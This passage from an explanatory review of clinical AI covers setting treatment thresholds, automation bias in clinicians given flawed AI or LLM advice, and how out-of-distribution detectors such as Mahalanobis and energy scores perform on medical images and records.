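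Hospitals often cannot retrain a commercial model. Davis and colleagues note that licences may forbid even recalibration and that vendors may not document how they trained their models. Some model owners release regular updates, such as the twice-yearly revisions of a widely used American surgical risk calculator, but a hospital may wait months for the next one. Hospitals also cannot report a covariate shift as such to the FDA's database of adverse events, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. Until the vendor acts, a hospital can change the threshold, if the product allows it, or switch the model off.

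## How a score becomes a clinical action

To set a threshold on medical grounds, a hospital has to know what happens to patients who score above it. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask about an AI tool, starting with what decision it changes. Once the hospital knows the decision, it can work out the threshold from the harm and benefit of the treatment.

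### The treatment threshold

Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the condition, and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. If the probability of the condition is p, the expected gain from treatment is

p × B − (1 − p) × H

This is positive when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which gives the rule

treat when p > H / (H + B)

Suppose the benefit of giving antibiotics to a patient with sepsis is nine times the harm of giving them to a patient without it. With H = 1 and B = 9, the threshold is 10%. The clinicians who gave thresholds between 5% and 40% for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, therefore judged the harm of an unnecessary operation to be between 1/19 and 2/3 of the benefit of a necessary one.

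The rule is reliable only if p is correct. Suppose a hospital moves the invented sepsis model to the low-prevalence ward without correcting it. A patient with a lactate of 2 gets a score of 20%, so a doctor gives antibiotics and expects a gain of 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1. The true probability on this ward is 4%, so the expected gain is actually 0.04 × 9 − 0.96 × 1 = −0.6, and the patient would be better off without the drug. At a lactate of 6, the model returns 86% and the true probability is 50%, but treatment is the right choice at either probability. A wrong probability changes the decision only if it and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

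Net benefit, which Cabanillas Silva and colleagues used to follow their models over time, measures the loss over a whole group of patients. Its formula weights each false positive by t/(1 − t). When the threshold t equals H/(H + B), this weight equals H/B, so the formula counts each needed treatment as 1, subtracts the harm of each needless one on the same scale and divides the result by the number of patients. Here are some plausible figures for 1,000 patients on the ward, 40 of whom have sepsis:

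| Policy at a threshold of 10% | Patients with sepsis treated | Other patients treated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncorrected model | 34 | 540 | −0.026 |
| Corrected model | 16 | 50 | 0.010 |
| Treat everybody | 40 | 960 | −0.067 |

The uncorrected model finds twice as many cases of sepsis as the corrected one, but following it does more harm than treating nobody. Its net benefit is 0.036 lower than the corrected model's, which is equivalent to losing 36 needed treatments per 1,000 patients. Both models have the same AUC, so comparing AUCs would not reveal this loss.

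### Forms of output

Clinicians often see something simpler than a probability, and each simplification removes information that might have made them suspicious:

| Form | What the clinician sees | What the clinician cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "86%" | Whether the developers had data on similar patients |
| Category | "High risk" | Also how close the score is to the next category |
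| Coloured flag | Red, amber or green | The same, and sometimes what the colour measures |
| Alert | A message or nothing | Whether silence means a low score or no score at all |
| Ranked worklist | A place in a queue | Whether all the scores have risen or fallen together |
| Automatic report | "No pneumothorax" | The score, the threshold and any doubt about the finding |

When the risk level on Hamada and colleagues' ECG machine changed between two recordings, a doctor could not have told whether the underlying score had moved slightly across a boundary or changed a great deal. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's mammography system draws boxes around suspicious areas but does not display their scores. A box that barely passed the threshold therefore looks the same as one that passed it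 easily.

Fluent text in written reports may also convey more confidence than the underlying output deserves. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this effect as plausible, but none of the studies it found had tested it directly.

Showing the doctor the model's score with the alert helps with borderline cases, but it can make an unfamiliar case more misleading. After a unit error, the sepsis model gives a healthy patient a score of 99.999%, which a doctor would probably find more convincing than an alert without a score.

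### When a low score means that nobody looks

The damage a wrong score does also depends on who looks at the case afterwards. Warren and colleagues list several uses of AI in breast screening: replacing one of the two human readers, supporting a reader's decision, and triage, in which low-risk cases get less human reading and high-risk cases get more. Autonomous systems such as IDx-DR have no human reader.

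Suppose a human reader finds 80% of cancers. An AI finds 90% on the machines its developers used but only 60% on a new one. If human and AI miss cancers independently, the share that at least gets flagged for a decision on recall is:

| Use of the AI | Familiar machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI read every case, and either can flag it | 98% | 92% |
| Human reads only the cases that the AI flags | 72% | 48% |
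| AI decides alone | 90% | 60% |

The same fault causes a loss of 6 percentage points in the first use, 24 in the second and 30 in the third. The real figures would differ, because a programme would set a lower threshold for triage than for recall, and because humans and AI tend to miss some of the same difficult cancers. But a human reader can compensate for a false low score only by reading the case.

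Even as a second reader, an AI replaces a person who might have noticed its mistakes. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one human reader with an AI on past British screening exams. Before arbitration, this raised cancer detection from about 8.6 to 10.2 per 1,000 women but missed 40 cancers that two humans had found.

In a ranked worklist, a low score delays the reading of a scan. The delay may not matter for a routine scan, but a patient with an unrecognised brain haemorrhage could deteriorate while waiting. On a ward, nurses still see patients who trigger no alert, but may feel less need to check on them.

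Screening with AI can work well on average. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 105,934 women. Interval cancers, those diagnosed between screens, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 per 1,000 with standard double reading. This is good evidence that the programme as a whole did not miss more cancers, but weaker evidence of what would happen after a change of equipment.

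### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard information that contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to the standard BI-RADS categories of suspicion, and gave them a suggestion for each one that they were told came from an AI. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

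Inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and 30% of them were wrong, which is a high error rate for a product on familiar images. The study compared right with wrong suggestions, so these figures do not show how accurate the radiologists would have been unaided.

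Experience offered more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% (19 of 30) to 23.3% (7 of 30). For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63.3%. With so few readers, one or two cautious readers could account for much of the difference. The test also concerned false findings, which a reader can inspect, whereas an AI that misses an aneurysm leaves no mark on the scan to check.

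In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations could be a remedy, using clinicians from hospitals in 13 American states. HealthDay (2023) reports that the clinicians judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, two of them without AI to establish a baseline. They estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see the AI's predictions with or without explanations, and made some of the models systematically biased.

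A standard model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations did not prevent the loss, even though they showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). This suggests that clinicians may miss a shortcut even when a heat map shows it.

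More recent trials have tested large language models, which give their advice as text. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

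Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed-advice group's average includes three cases with correct advice. If scores on those cases were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The loss might have been larger if every physician had read the advice, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% consulted it. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

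A warning about the individual case seems more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating. The researchers calculated both case-level signals by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Physicians who saw the added information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

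This preprint cannot show which addition helped. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error. They may be good at detecting a mistake that someone has inserted into an otherwise ordinary case, but a patient with a new disease could be unfamiliar to all of them, so the light might be green despite the error.

### When clinicians reject correct advice

In real screening, radiologists have sometimes trusted AI too little. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes Dembrower and colleagues' 2025 analysis of 54,991 women in a Swedish screening trial. Two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram, and radiologists then held a consensus discussion to decide which of the flagged women to recall. They recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Yet 22% of the women recalled after only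 the AI flagged them had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after only one radiologist did.

Those percentages alone do not prove that the radiologists should have recalled more women. If they recalled only the most suspicious AI cases, we would expect a high share of cancers. But multiplying the figures gives about 10 detected cancers per 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, against 5 per 1,000 flagged only by one radiologist, so the AI's flags were at least as worthy of attention. Dembrower and colleagues note that the signs of cancer may have been less obvious to a radiologist on the mammograms flagged only by the AI. Tracking later cancer diagnoses should show how many cancers the radiologists wrongly dismissed in their discussions.

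Warren and colleagues already have that follow-up for their British study, which used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres. They compared the original two human readers with a combination of the first human reader and Google's AI. When a case needed arbitration under the centre's rules, a pair drawn from 22 readers made a new decision. The pairs made 8,732 of these decisions.

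After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, counting every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. Specificity was 96.8% in the AI arm and 96.5% in the human arm. The AI reduced initial human readings by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other.

Arbitration removed much of the AI's potential advantage. Before arbitration, at least one reader in the AI arm had flagged 32.4% of the cancers later found between screens. After arbitration, the figure fell to 8.8%, close to the human arm's 5.9%. The panels overruled 93 correct AI recalls, including 13 for cancers that the original screening had found, and 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls.

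Of the 2,400 AI recalls that the panels overruled, 93 (3.9%) were for women with cancer. By the treatment threshold, recalling all 2,400 would have been better only if finding one of those cancers early was worth more than about 25 needless recalls. Experts had marked the cancer's position for 84 of the 93 women, and for 36 of them the AI recalled the right woman but marked the wrong place. The panels could also compare earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use.

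These results conflict less than they appear to, because the settings differed. Dratsch and colleagues' readers worked alone, with an apparently reliable AI that suggested a complete answer, while the screening panels discussed cases together and knew that most recalls are false alarms. However much people trust an AI, the harder task is to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and a doctor rejects a fifth of them all without being able to tell which are wrong, the doctor will reject about 20 wrong recommendations and 180 right ones.

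### What a clinician can catch

Clinicians have a reasonable chance of catching a wrong score when other information contradicts it. A doctor who knows a patient has just had a seizure can discount a lactate of 6. A nurse will doubt a 99.999% risk of sepsis in a patient who is sitting up and eating lunch. The London panels could see that a marked area had not changed since the previous mammogram.

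Without such a contradiction, a clinician may see no sign at the bedside that a blood sample stood in a warm room or that an oximeter reads four points too high. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, so they may check it least when checking is most needed. A doctor's agreement with the AI is not always an independent check either. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, when radiology residents changed only their confidence after seeing the AI's output, the main reason they gave was that they trusted it more than their own first judgement.

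False low scores are even harder to catch. At the London centres, a case never went to a panel if the first reader and the AI both found nothing suspicious. Only 0.9% of the AI's training images came from Siemens machines, and on the 35 cancers imaged with those machines, sensitivity after arbitration was still 5.7 percentage points lower in the AI arm than in the human arm. That is a difference of about two cancers, so it could be due to chance.

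One person also can't be expected to notice a gradual rise in missed cases. The readers in London examined about 6,000 women a year on average. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, each reader would see about 48 cancers a year. The drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% in the earlier monitoring example would therefore mean only about five more missed cancers a year for one reader.

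## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is software that tries to measure how much a new input differs from the development data. People who read mammograms or answer alerts can't compare each new patient with the thousands in that data. The detector expresses the difference as one number and flags the input if that number passes a threshold, so that a person can review the case before anyone acts on the prediction. Input quality checks test whether a measurement is sound, and monitoring tests compare groups of patients. A detector has to judge each input individually, even if the input is sharp and complete.

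### The main types of detector

The simplest detector uses the clinical model's own confidence:

score = the largest of the softmax probabilities p_1, …, p_K

One detector flags an input when the maximum softmax probability, the highest probability the model assigns to any class, is low. It needs only the model's output and requires almost no additional computation. It fails whenever an unfamiliar input produces a confident prediction. When a unit conversion is missing, the sepsis model returns 99.999%, so this detector would rank the erroneous input among the most familiar.

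The energy score uses the logits instead:

energy = −T × ln(e^(z_1/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

T is a temperature, usually 1, and a high energy triggers a flag. The chest X-ray model described earlier gives pneumonia a probability of 93.6% both for logits of 4, 1 and 0 and for logits of −6, −9 and −10. The energies are −4.1 and 5.9, so this score can separate inputs that have the same softmax probabilities. It takes just as little compute, but it misses unfamiliar inputs that produce large logits, which a ReLU network can easily produce far from the development data.

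The Mahalanobis distance uses the features from one of the network's hidden layers. Developers calculate the average feature list μ_c for each class c in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. The score for an input with features f is the distance to the nearest class:

distance = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

If the features are uncorrelated, this distance is the sum of the squared deviations, each divided by that feature's variance. Suppose the only features were heart rate, with a standard deviation of 20 beats per minute, and blood pH, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A heart rate 20 beats per minute above average would add 1 to the distance, and a pH 0.2 below average would add 16. The detector is therefore least sensitive to changes in the features that varied most in the development data. The choice of layer also matters.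 *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best layer for detecting one kind of artefact can be the worst for another.

A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to individual training cases instead of class averages:

score = ‖f − f_(k)‖

where f_(k) is the k-th closest case. If k is 10 and the development data contain only three patients with septic shock, the tenth neighbour of a new patient with septic shock will be someone quite different, so the detector may flag a condition that the developers did include.

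The hospital also needs the features of all the training cases. Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *DIsoN*, point out that privacy rules, commercial secrecy or the size of the data often prevent developers from sending these with the model. They propose leaving the training data with the developer and having the two sites exchange only network parameters. The sites jointly train a network to distinguish the new scan from the training scans, and count the rounds this takes. A scan that takes few rounds to separate is probably unfamiliar. A drawback is that every scan requires a new training run.

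Other detectors use a second trained network instead of the clinical model. A density model estimates the probability p(x) of an input x and flags the input if −ln p(x) is high. A reconstruction model learns to compress and rebuild familiar images, and flags an image x if the rebuilt version x̂ differs too much from it, for example if ‖x − x̂‖² is large. It misses unfamiliar images that it can also rebuild well.

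Density models can assign a high density to images that look nothing like real ones. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels that vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A typical image then has a squared distance of about 1,000 from the average. A blank image, with every pixel at 0, has a distance of 0 and therefore the highest density, although no real image looks like it. Anthony and colleagues cite studies in which density models gave unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones because the background dominated the result.

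| Detector | What it needs at the hospital | Extra work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | The model's probabilities | Almost none |
| Energy | The model's logits | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis distance | Hidden features, class averages and a covariance matrix | A few matrix multiplications |
| Nearest neighbour | Hidden features of all training cases | A search through those cases |
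| Density or reconstruction | A second network | One run of that network, or many for some types |

A hospital that sees only a commercial model's final score cannot calculate the energy, Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour scores itself, so the vendor would have to build them in.

### Two measures of a detector

A detector's AUC, usually written as AUROC, is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen OOD input as less familiar than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. It does not measure the clinical model's accuracy.

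The second measure is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, which literally means the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of OOD inputs. Setting that threshold requires a collection of OOD inputs, which a hospital rarely has, so many studies instead choose the threshold at which 95% of familiar inputs pass and report the share of OOD inputs that also pass. They call this the false-positive rate too, or FPR95, because they count a familiar input as a positive, although "miss rate" is a clearer name.

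Suppose the scores of familiar and OOD inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, with means two standard deviations apart. The AUC is high, at 0.92, but at the threshold where 95% of familiar inputs pass, 36% of OOD inputs also pass.

The gap can be much larger when the curves have different shapes. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) tested a skin tumour model on photographs of faces. The energy score separated the faces from tumour images with an AUC of 0.80, but detected none of them at the usual threshold. The faces must have scored as less familiar than most tumour images but more familiar than the strangest 5%.

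### Obvious and subtle differences

Detectors work best on inputs that a person would also recognise as wrong. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), by employees of the medical AI company VUNO, used 61,143 images to test whether software could tell colour photographs of the retina from other images, such as chest X-rays and brain scans. One detector was a neural network, and the other was a set of decision trees that used 39 simple properties, such as whether the image was round with dark corners. Both had an AUC of 1.000. At the lowest resolution, the network was 99.7% accurate on the external test set and the trees were 99.9% accurate.

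The study recommends the trees because they took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, while the network took 183. But loading the network and the image took 173 of those 183 milliseconds. If a hospital kept both detectors in memory, the remaining work would take about 10 milliseconds for the network and 16 for the trees. The study also lists two of its four external collections among its training data, so the external test may have been easier than it appears. The broader conclusion still seems right, since a few simple rules are probably enough to keep chest X-rays out of a retinal model. Those rules would not detect images from a new retinal camera or images of an eye disease that the model was not trained to recognize.

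Park and colleagues tested both kinds of difference with models for skin tumours, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease. The last two columns show the share of unfamiliar inputs caught when 95% of familiar ones pass:

| Unfamiliar input | Model's accuracy, familiar and unfamiliar | Mahalanobis | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin: photographs of faces | Not applicable | 100% | 0% |
| Skin: another tumour collection | 92.1%, 74.0% | 10% | 14% |
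| Lungs: sounds from YouTube | Not applicable | 98% | 8% |
| Lungs: recordings from another stethoscope | 78.5%, 2.1% | 46% | 7% |
| Parkinson's: healthy people imitating patients | 82.0%, 26.7% | 98% | 70% |

The Mahalanobis detector caught nearly all the faces and YouTube sounds, but missed 90% of the tumour images and more than half of the stethoscope recordings. A user might notice a photograph of a face, but a tumour image from another collection looks normal. The 2.1% accuracy is far below chance, so labelling differences may explain part of that fall.

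The pattern is similar in pathology, where Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, compared 40 existing detectors with their own on more than 14,700 slides. The familiar slides showed the two most common types of lung cancer. Their detector, ZIO, uses a foundation model, a large network that other researchers had pretrained on slides and written reports. For each lung cancer, ZIO averages two lists of features, one from the cancer's written name and one from a single example slide. It then scores a new slide by its highest similarity to either average. These are the results for two of the unfamiliar cancers:

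| Detector | Brain tumour: AUC | Brain tumour: miss rate | Breast cancer: AUC | Breast cancer: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.775 | 84% | 0.781 | 82% |
| Energy | 0.766 | 86% | 0.772 | 83% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.784 | 89% | 0.792 | 85% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.949 | 33% | 0.936 | 42% |
| ZIO | 0.989 | 5% | 0.955 | 23% |

Even ZIO failed to flag almost a quarter of the breast cancers. On rare lung cancers, its AUC fell to 0.870, still above the Mahalanobis distance's 0.797. Rare lung cancers may be the cases where a hospital most needs a warning, because a model trained only on the two common types can only output one of them.

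ZIO's lead over the older detectors may be partly due to how they were tested. Most of the older detectors need a trained classifier, and Kahya and colleagues built one from an image network adapted to process lists of features. They acknowledge that pathologists' software more often uses a simpler classifier. ZIO's performance also depended heavily on the foundation model. On one set of colon cancer slides, ZIO missed 6% with a model that processes the whole slide and 80% with one that processes small patches.

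### Why subtle differences are hard to detect

A detector can be much less accurate when it has not been trained on the kind of unfamiliar input it must find. Suppose a group of unfamiliar patients differs from the familiar ones by half a standard deviation on each of 16 independent measurements. A classifier trained to recognise that group could add up the 16 differences and reach an AUC of 0.92. A Mahalanobis detector is fitted only to the familiar patients, so it adds up squared deviations on all 16 measurements, whether each value is high or low. Its average score is 16 for familiar patients and 20 for unfamiliar ones, but scores vary so much between patients that the AUC is only about 0.67.

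Giving the detector examples of the expected problem can therefore help. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, studied a model that outlines lung tumours on CT scans. The model usually outlines a "tumour" even when the patient doesn't have lung cancer. Their detector examines the features around that outline. They trained it on as few as 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar scans. Its AUC was above 0.93 for other chest conditions, such as a blood clot in the lung, and above 0.99 for scans of the abdomen. The next best method scored four to seven points lower on the chest conditions.

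The detector also did well on two kinds of scan missing from its training examples, COVID-19 and breast cancer, with AUCs above 0.94. Those examples did include chest scans of patients who had tested negative for COVID-19, however, so the new scans were not entirely different. In the experiment with keyboards and porcupines described earlier, training on known outliers did not help with animals that resembled the real classes. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan present their method as a filter for foreseeable problems, such as a scan sent to the wrong software, rather than for every possible shift.

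Hospital records present the same difficulty, since most patients have ordinary values on most measurements. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà could identify newborns but hardly any of the other patient groups they had left out of training. In a thesis six years later, Azizmalayeri benchmarked detectors on tabular medical data under several kinds of shift and similarly found that they caught obvious cases but struggled with subtle ones. The thesis also proposes using detection when a hospital validates a model, to identify which of its patients differ from the development data. This could be useful even if the detector misclassifies individual patients, because the hospital could compare the model's accuracy on the patients flagged as different with its accuracy on the rest.

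### Rankings that change with the task

In *OpenMIBOOD*, detectors that did well on everyday photographs were often not the best choice for medical images, so a hospital cannot simply adopt the detector with the best published results. The paper tested 24 detectors that can be added to a finished model without retraining it, using 14 datasets and three clinical models. The models classify cells on tissue slides, instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The unfamiliar inputs ranged from surgical smoke and a different scanner to strokes, brain tumours and scans of the heart.

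The researchers tuned the detectors' settings on part of each unfamiliar dataset and tested them on the rest. A hospital cannot do this for a problem it has not yet encountered, so the same detectors might do worse there.

Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* that the ranking also depends on what the underlying network has learned. Their clinical task was to recognise whether a fetal ultrasound image showed the abdomen, brain, thighbone or chest. They trained networks for this task and for three others: identifying the scanner, identifying the image type and estimating the mother's weight category. For each task, they used eight ways of measuring uncertainty and trained five networks with each, making 160 networks in total.

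Networks trained to identify the scanner were best at detecting images from another hospital or from less advanced machines in Africa. They had to learn about texture and noise, which networks trained on clinical tasks could ignore. But the clinical networks were best by far at detecting images of other body parts from the original collection. When such images came from another hospital, the scanner networks were slightly better, perhaps because some came from different probes. A hospital that wants to detect both new scanners and wrong views might therefore need two detectors.

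### The Invisible Gorilla effect

Anthony and colleagues found that inputs less like the development data are often no easier to detect, although most researchers assume they are. They named this effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting the passes of basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

Researchers trained networks to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, using 25,266 images without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested 40 detectors on images that did contain ink or colour charts, each labelled by colour. Most detectors did better on red ink than on black or green ink, even though red ink looks more like the lesions, which were reddish brown on average. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. If detection depended on distance from the development data, black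 and green ink should have been easier to detect.

The images with black ink might have differed in some other way, so the researchers also digitally recoloured the charts. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave the others the colour of a lesion. Most detectors again did worse on the charts that did not look like lesions.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright on a chest X-ray, and added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC fell by 6.3% when the squares changed from very bright to very dark. The researchers then darkened the heart in all the training images and trained new networks, to change which features the networks learned. Dark squares were now easier to detect, and the AUC fell by 4.3% when the squares changed from very dark to very bright. The brightness of the squares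 alone could not explain both results.

On the real skin images, the average loss of AUC depended on the type of detector:

| Type of detector | Average fall in AUC for colours unlike a lesion |
|---|---|
| Based on hidden features, such as Mahalanobis | 7.1 points |
| Based on the model's confidence, such as softmax | 1.5 points |
| Built into the network during training | 6.5 points |
| Separate from the clinical model | 6.8 points |

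Only one detector, which reconstructs images with a diffusion model, showed no fall in any of the three skin tests. The effect also appeared in photographs of factory products. A nearest-neighbour detector's AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.37 on metal nuts, although this test had only 16 images with ink.

The small drop in performance for confidence-based detectors does not make them a better choice, because they started from a lower level. None of the 13 exceeded an AUC of 0.77 on the real colour charts, whereas the best feature-based detector still exceeded 0.95 on charts with dissimilar colours.

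Anthony and colleagues trace the effect to how detectors such as Mahalanobis weight features. In their networks, the features that responded most to ink colour tended to be the ones that already varied widely among familiar images. The Mahalanobis formula divides by that variance, so a large change in colour adds little to the distance, as with the fast heart rate in the earlier example. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions from the features shrank the gap between colours for several detectors. Varying the colours during training was less reliable, and its stronger form reduced the clinical model's accuracy by 5.5 points.

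The missed marks reduced the classifier's accuracy by about 20 points for purple ink and about 9 for black ink. The proposed correction requires someone to know in advance that colour is the problem, and the study did not test whether differences in shape or texture have a similar effect.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

A common objection to OOD detectors is that doctors need to know whether a prediction is wrong, not whether the input is unusual. A model can be right about an unfamiliar patient and wrong about a familiar one. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, measured both abilities for 16 detectors. They trained networks on skin images without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then tested them on images that had these additions. These are the AUCs for one of their two network designs:

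| Detector | Skin: finding rulers | Skin: finding errors | Breast: finding annotations | Breast: finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Energy | 0.485 | 0.636 | 0.576 | 0.698 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |

The Mahalanobis distance was much better than the network's confidence at detecting additions to the images, such as a ruler. On the breast images, however, it was hardly better than chance at finding wrong diagnoses. Confidence was more useful for finding wrong diagnoses but could barely detect the additions. They sometimes made the network more confident, possibly because a ruler happened to resemble a pattern associated with a diagnosis in the training images.

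The fetal ultrasound study supports the same conclusion. The scanner networks were often the best detectors, but the clinical model was less accurate on the images it kept when Wong and colleagues used those networks, rather than the clinical networks' own uncertainty, to decide which images to leave to a person. They conclude that a hospital should choose the measure by its purpose, giving more weight to detection when monitoring whether the data have changed and to finding errors when deciding which cases to refer.

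Another reply to the objection, from Anthony and Kamnitsas, is that a correct prediction may not deserve trust. They manually covered the rulers and annotations in all 478 images with patches from the same image, then ran the networks again. Some diagnoses had been correct only because of the ruler or annotation. Filtering by confidence increased the share of such diagnoses among the remaining unfamiliar images. A test that counts only errors would treat these diagnoses as successes, although the networks could get similar cases wrong at a hospital that places its rulers differently.

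They therefore suggest using both types of detector, first discarding images with a large Mahalanobis distance and then those with low confidence. Predictions on the remaining images were more accurate, and fewer of those images were unfamiliar, but the system also discarded more cases. Whether this is worthwhile depends on who reads the discarded cases and how much time they have.

Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection: most detectors do not measure unfamiliarity either. In their experiments described earlier, networks were uncertain about some familiar photographs and computed much the same features for dogs as for cats. They argue that larger models, more data, and combining features with logits do not fix this mismatch, and that density models have their own fundamental limits.

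Their objection seems right for detectors that depend entirely on what the clinical model has learned. But the scanner networks in the ultrasound study and the foundation model in the pathology study retained information that the clinical task did not require. This extra information makes it more likely that a new disease will produce detectably different features, though a detector could still miss some diseases.

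### How often a flag is right

Even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 1% of inputs are OOD, and that a detector catches 95% of them while flagging 5% of familiar inputs. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and 9,900 are familiar:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OOD | 95 | 5 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags are right, or about 16%. A department that processes 200 images a day would get about 12 flags, two of them for out-of-distribution inputs. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1%.

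These assumptions are optimistic for inputs that differ only subtly from the training data. At the same false-alarm rate, the Mahalanobis detector in the pathology study caught 58% of the breast cancers. If 1% of slides were breast cancers, about 11% of its flags would be correct.

A doctor may care more about how many of the flagged predictions are wrong. Suppose the clinical model is wrong for 10% of familiar inputs and 40% of OOD inputs, and that the familiar inputs the detector wrongly flags are no harder than the rest. The 590 flagged cases then contain about 88 wrong predictions, or 15%, compared with 10% of all cases. Reviewing every flag would catch fewer than one in ten of the model's 1,030 errors, so a detector of this kind cannot replace other ways of finding errors.

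But if an event such as a scanner upgrade suddenly made half of all inputs OOD, 95% of flagged inputs would actually be OOD. A sharp rise in flags is therefore much stronger evidence of a problem than any single flag.

### Showing familiarity to users

Software could show how familiar an input is and let the user decide whether to rely on the prediction, instead of withholding it. Park and colleagues tested this with 192 people recruited online who were not medical experts. Each person saw 24 invented results from apps for skin cancer, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease. Half the results came with a "confidence score" from 0 to 100, based on an OOD detector. On this scale, almost all familiar inputs scored at least 90. Participants rated how much they trusted each result and whether they would base a medical decision on it.

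The score had a larger effect on trust (effect size 0.39) than on decisions (0.18), on a scale where 0.1 usually counts as small and 0.3 as medium. The effect on decisions was larger when the app reported a disease (0.26) than when it did not (0.10). That is unfortunate, because a false "no disease" gives the user no other reason to see a doctor.

People also learned something about which inputs suited the model. After seeing the examples for each app, they had to pick the ones the model could interpret with confidence. Their choices overlapped with the right answer by 0.75 for images and about 0.65 for sounds and movement data, where 1 is a perfect match.

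The participants knew that the data were not their own and that nothing depended on their answers. They may also have judged the input directly, since a face is obviously not a skin tumour. Park and colleagues acknowledge that showing random scores would help to separate these effects. The study also does not show how doctors would respond.

The score would also be wrong for many of the inputs that matter most. The Mahalanobis detector accepted 90% of the tumour images from the other collection. All of the accepted images would have received a confidence score of 90 or more, though the model's accuracy on that collection was only 74%.

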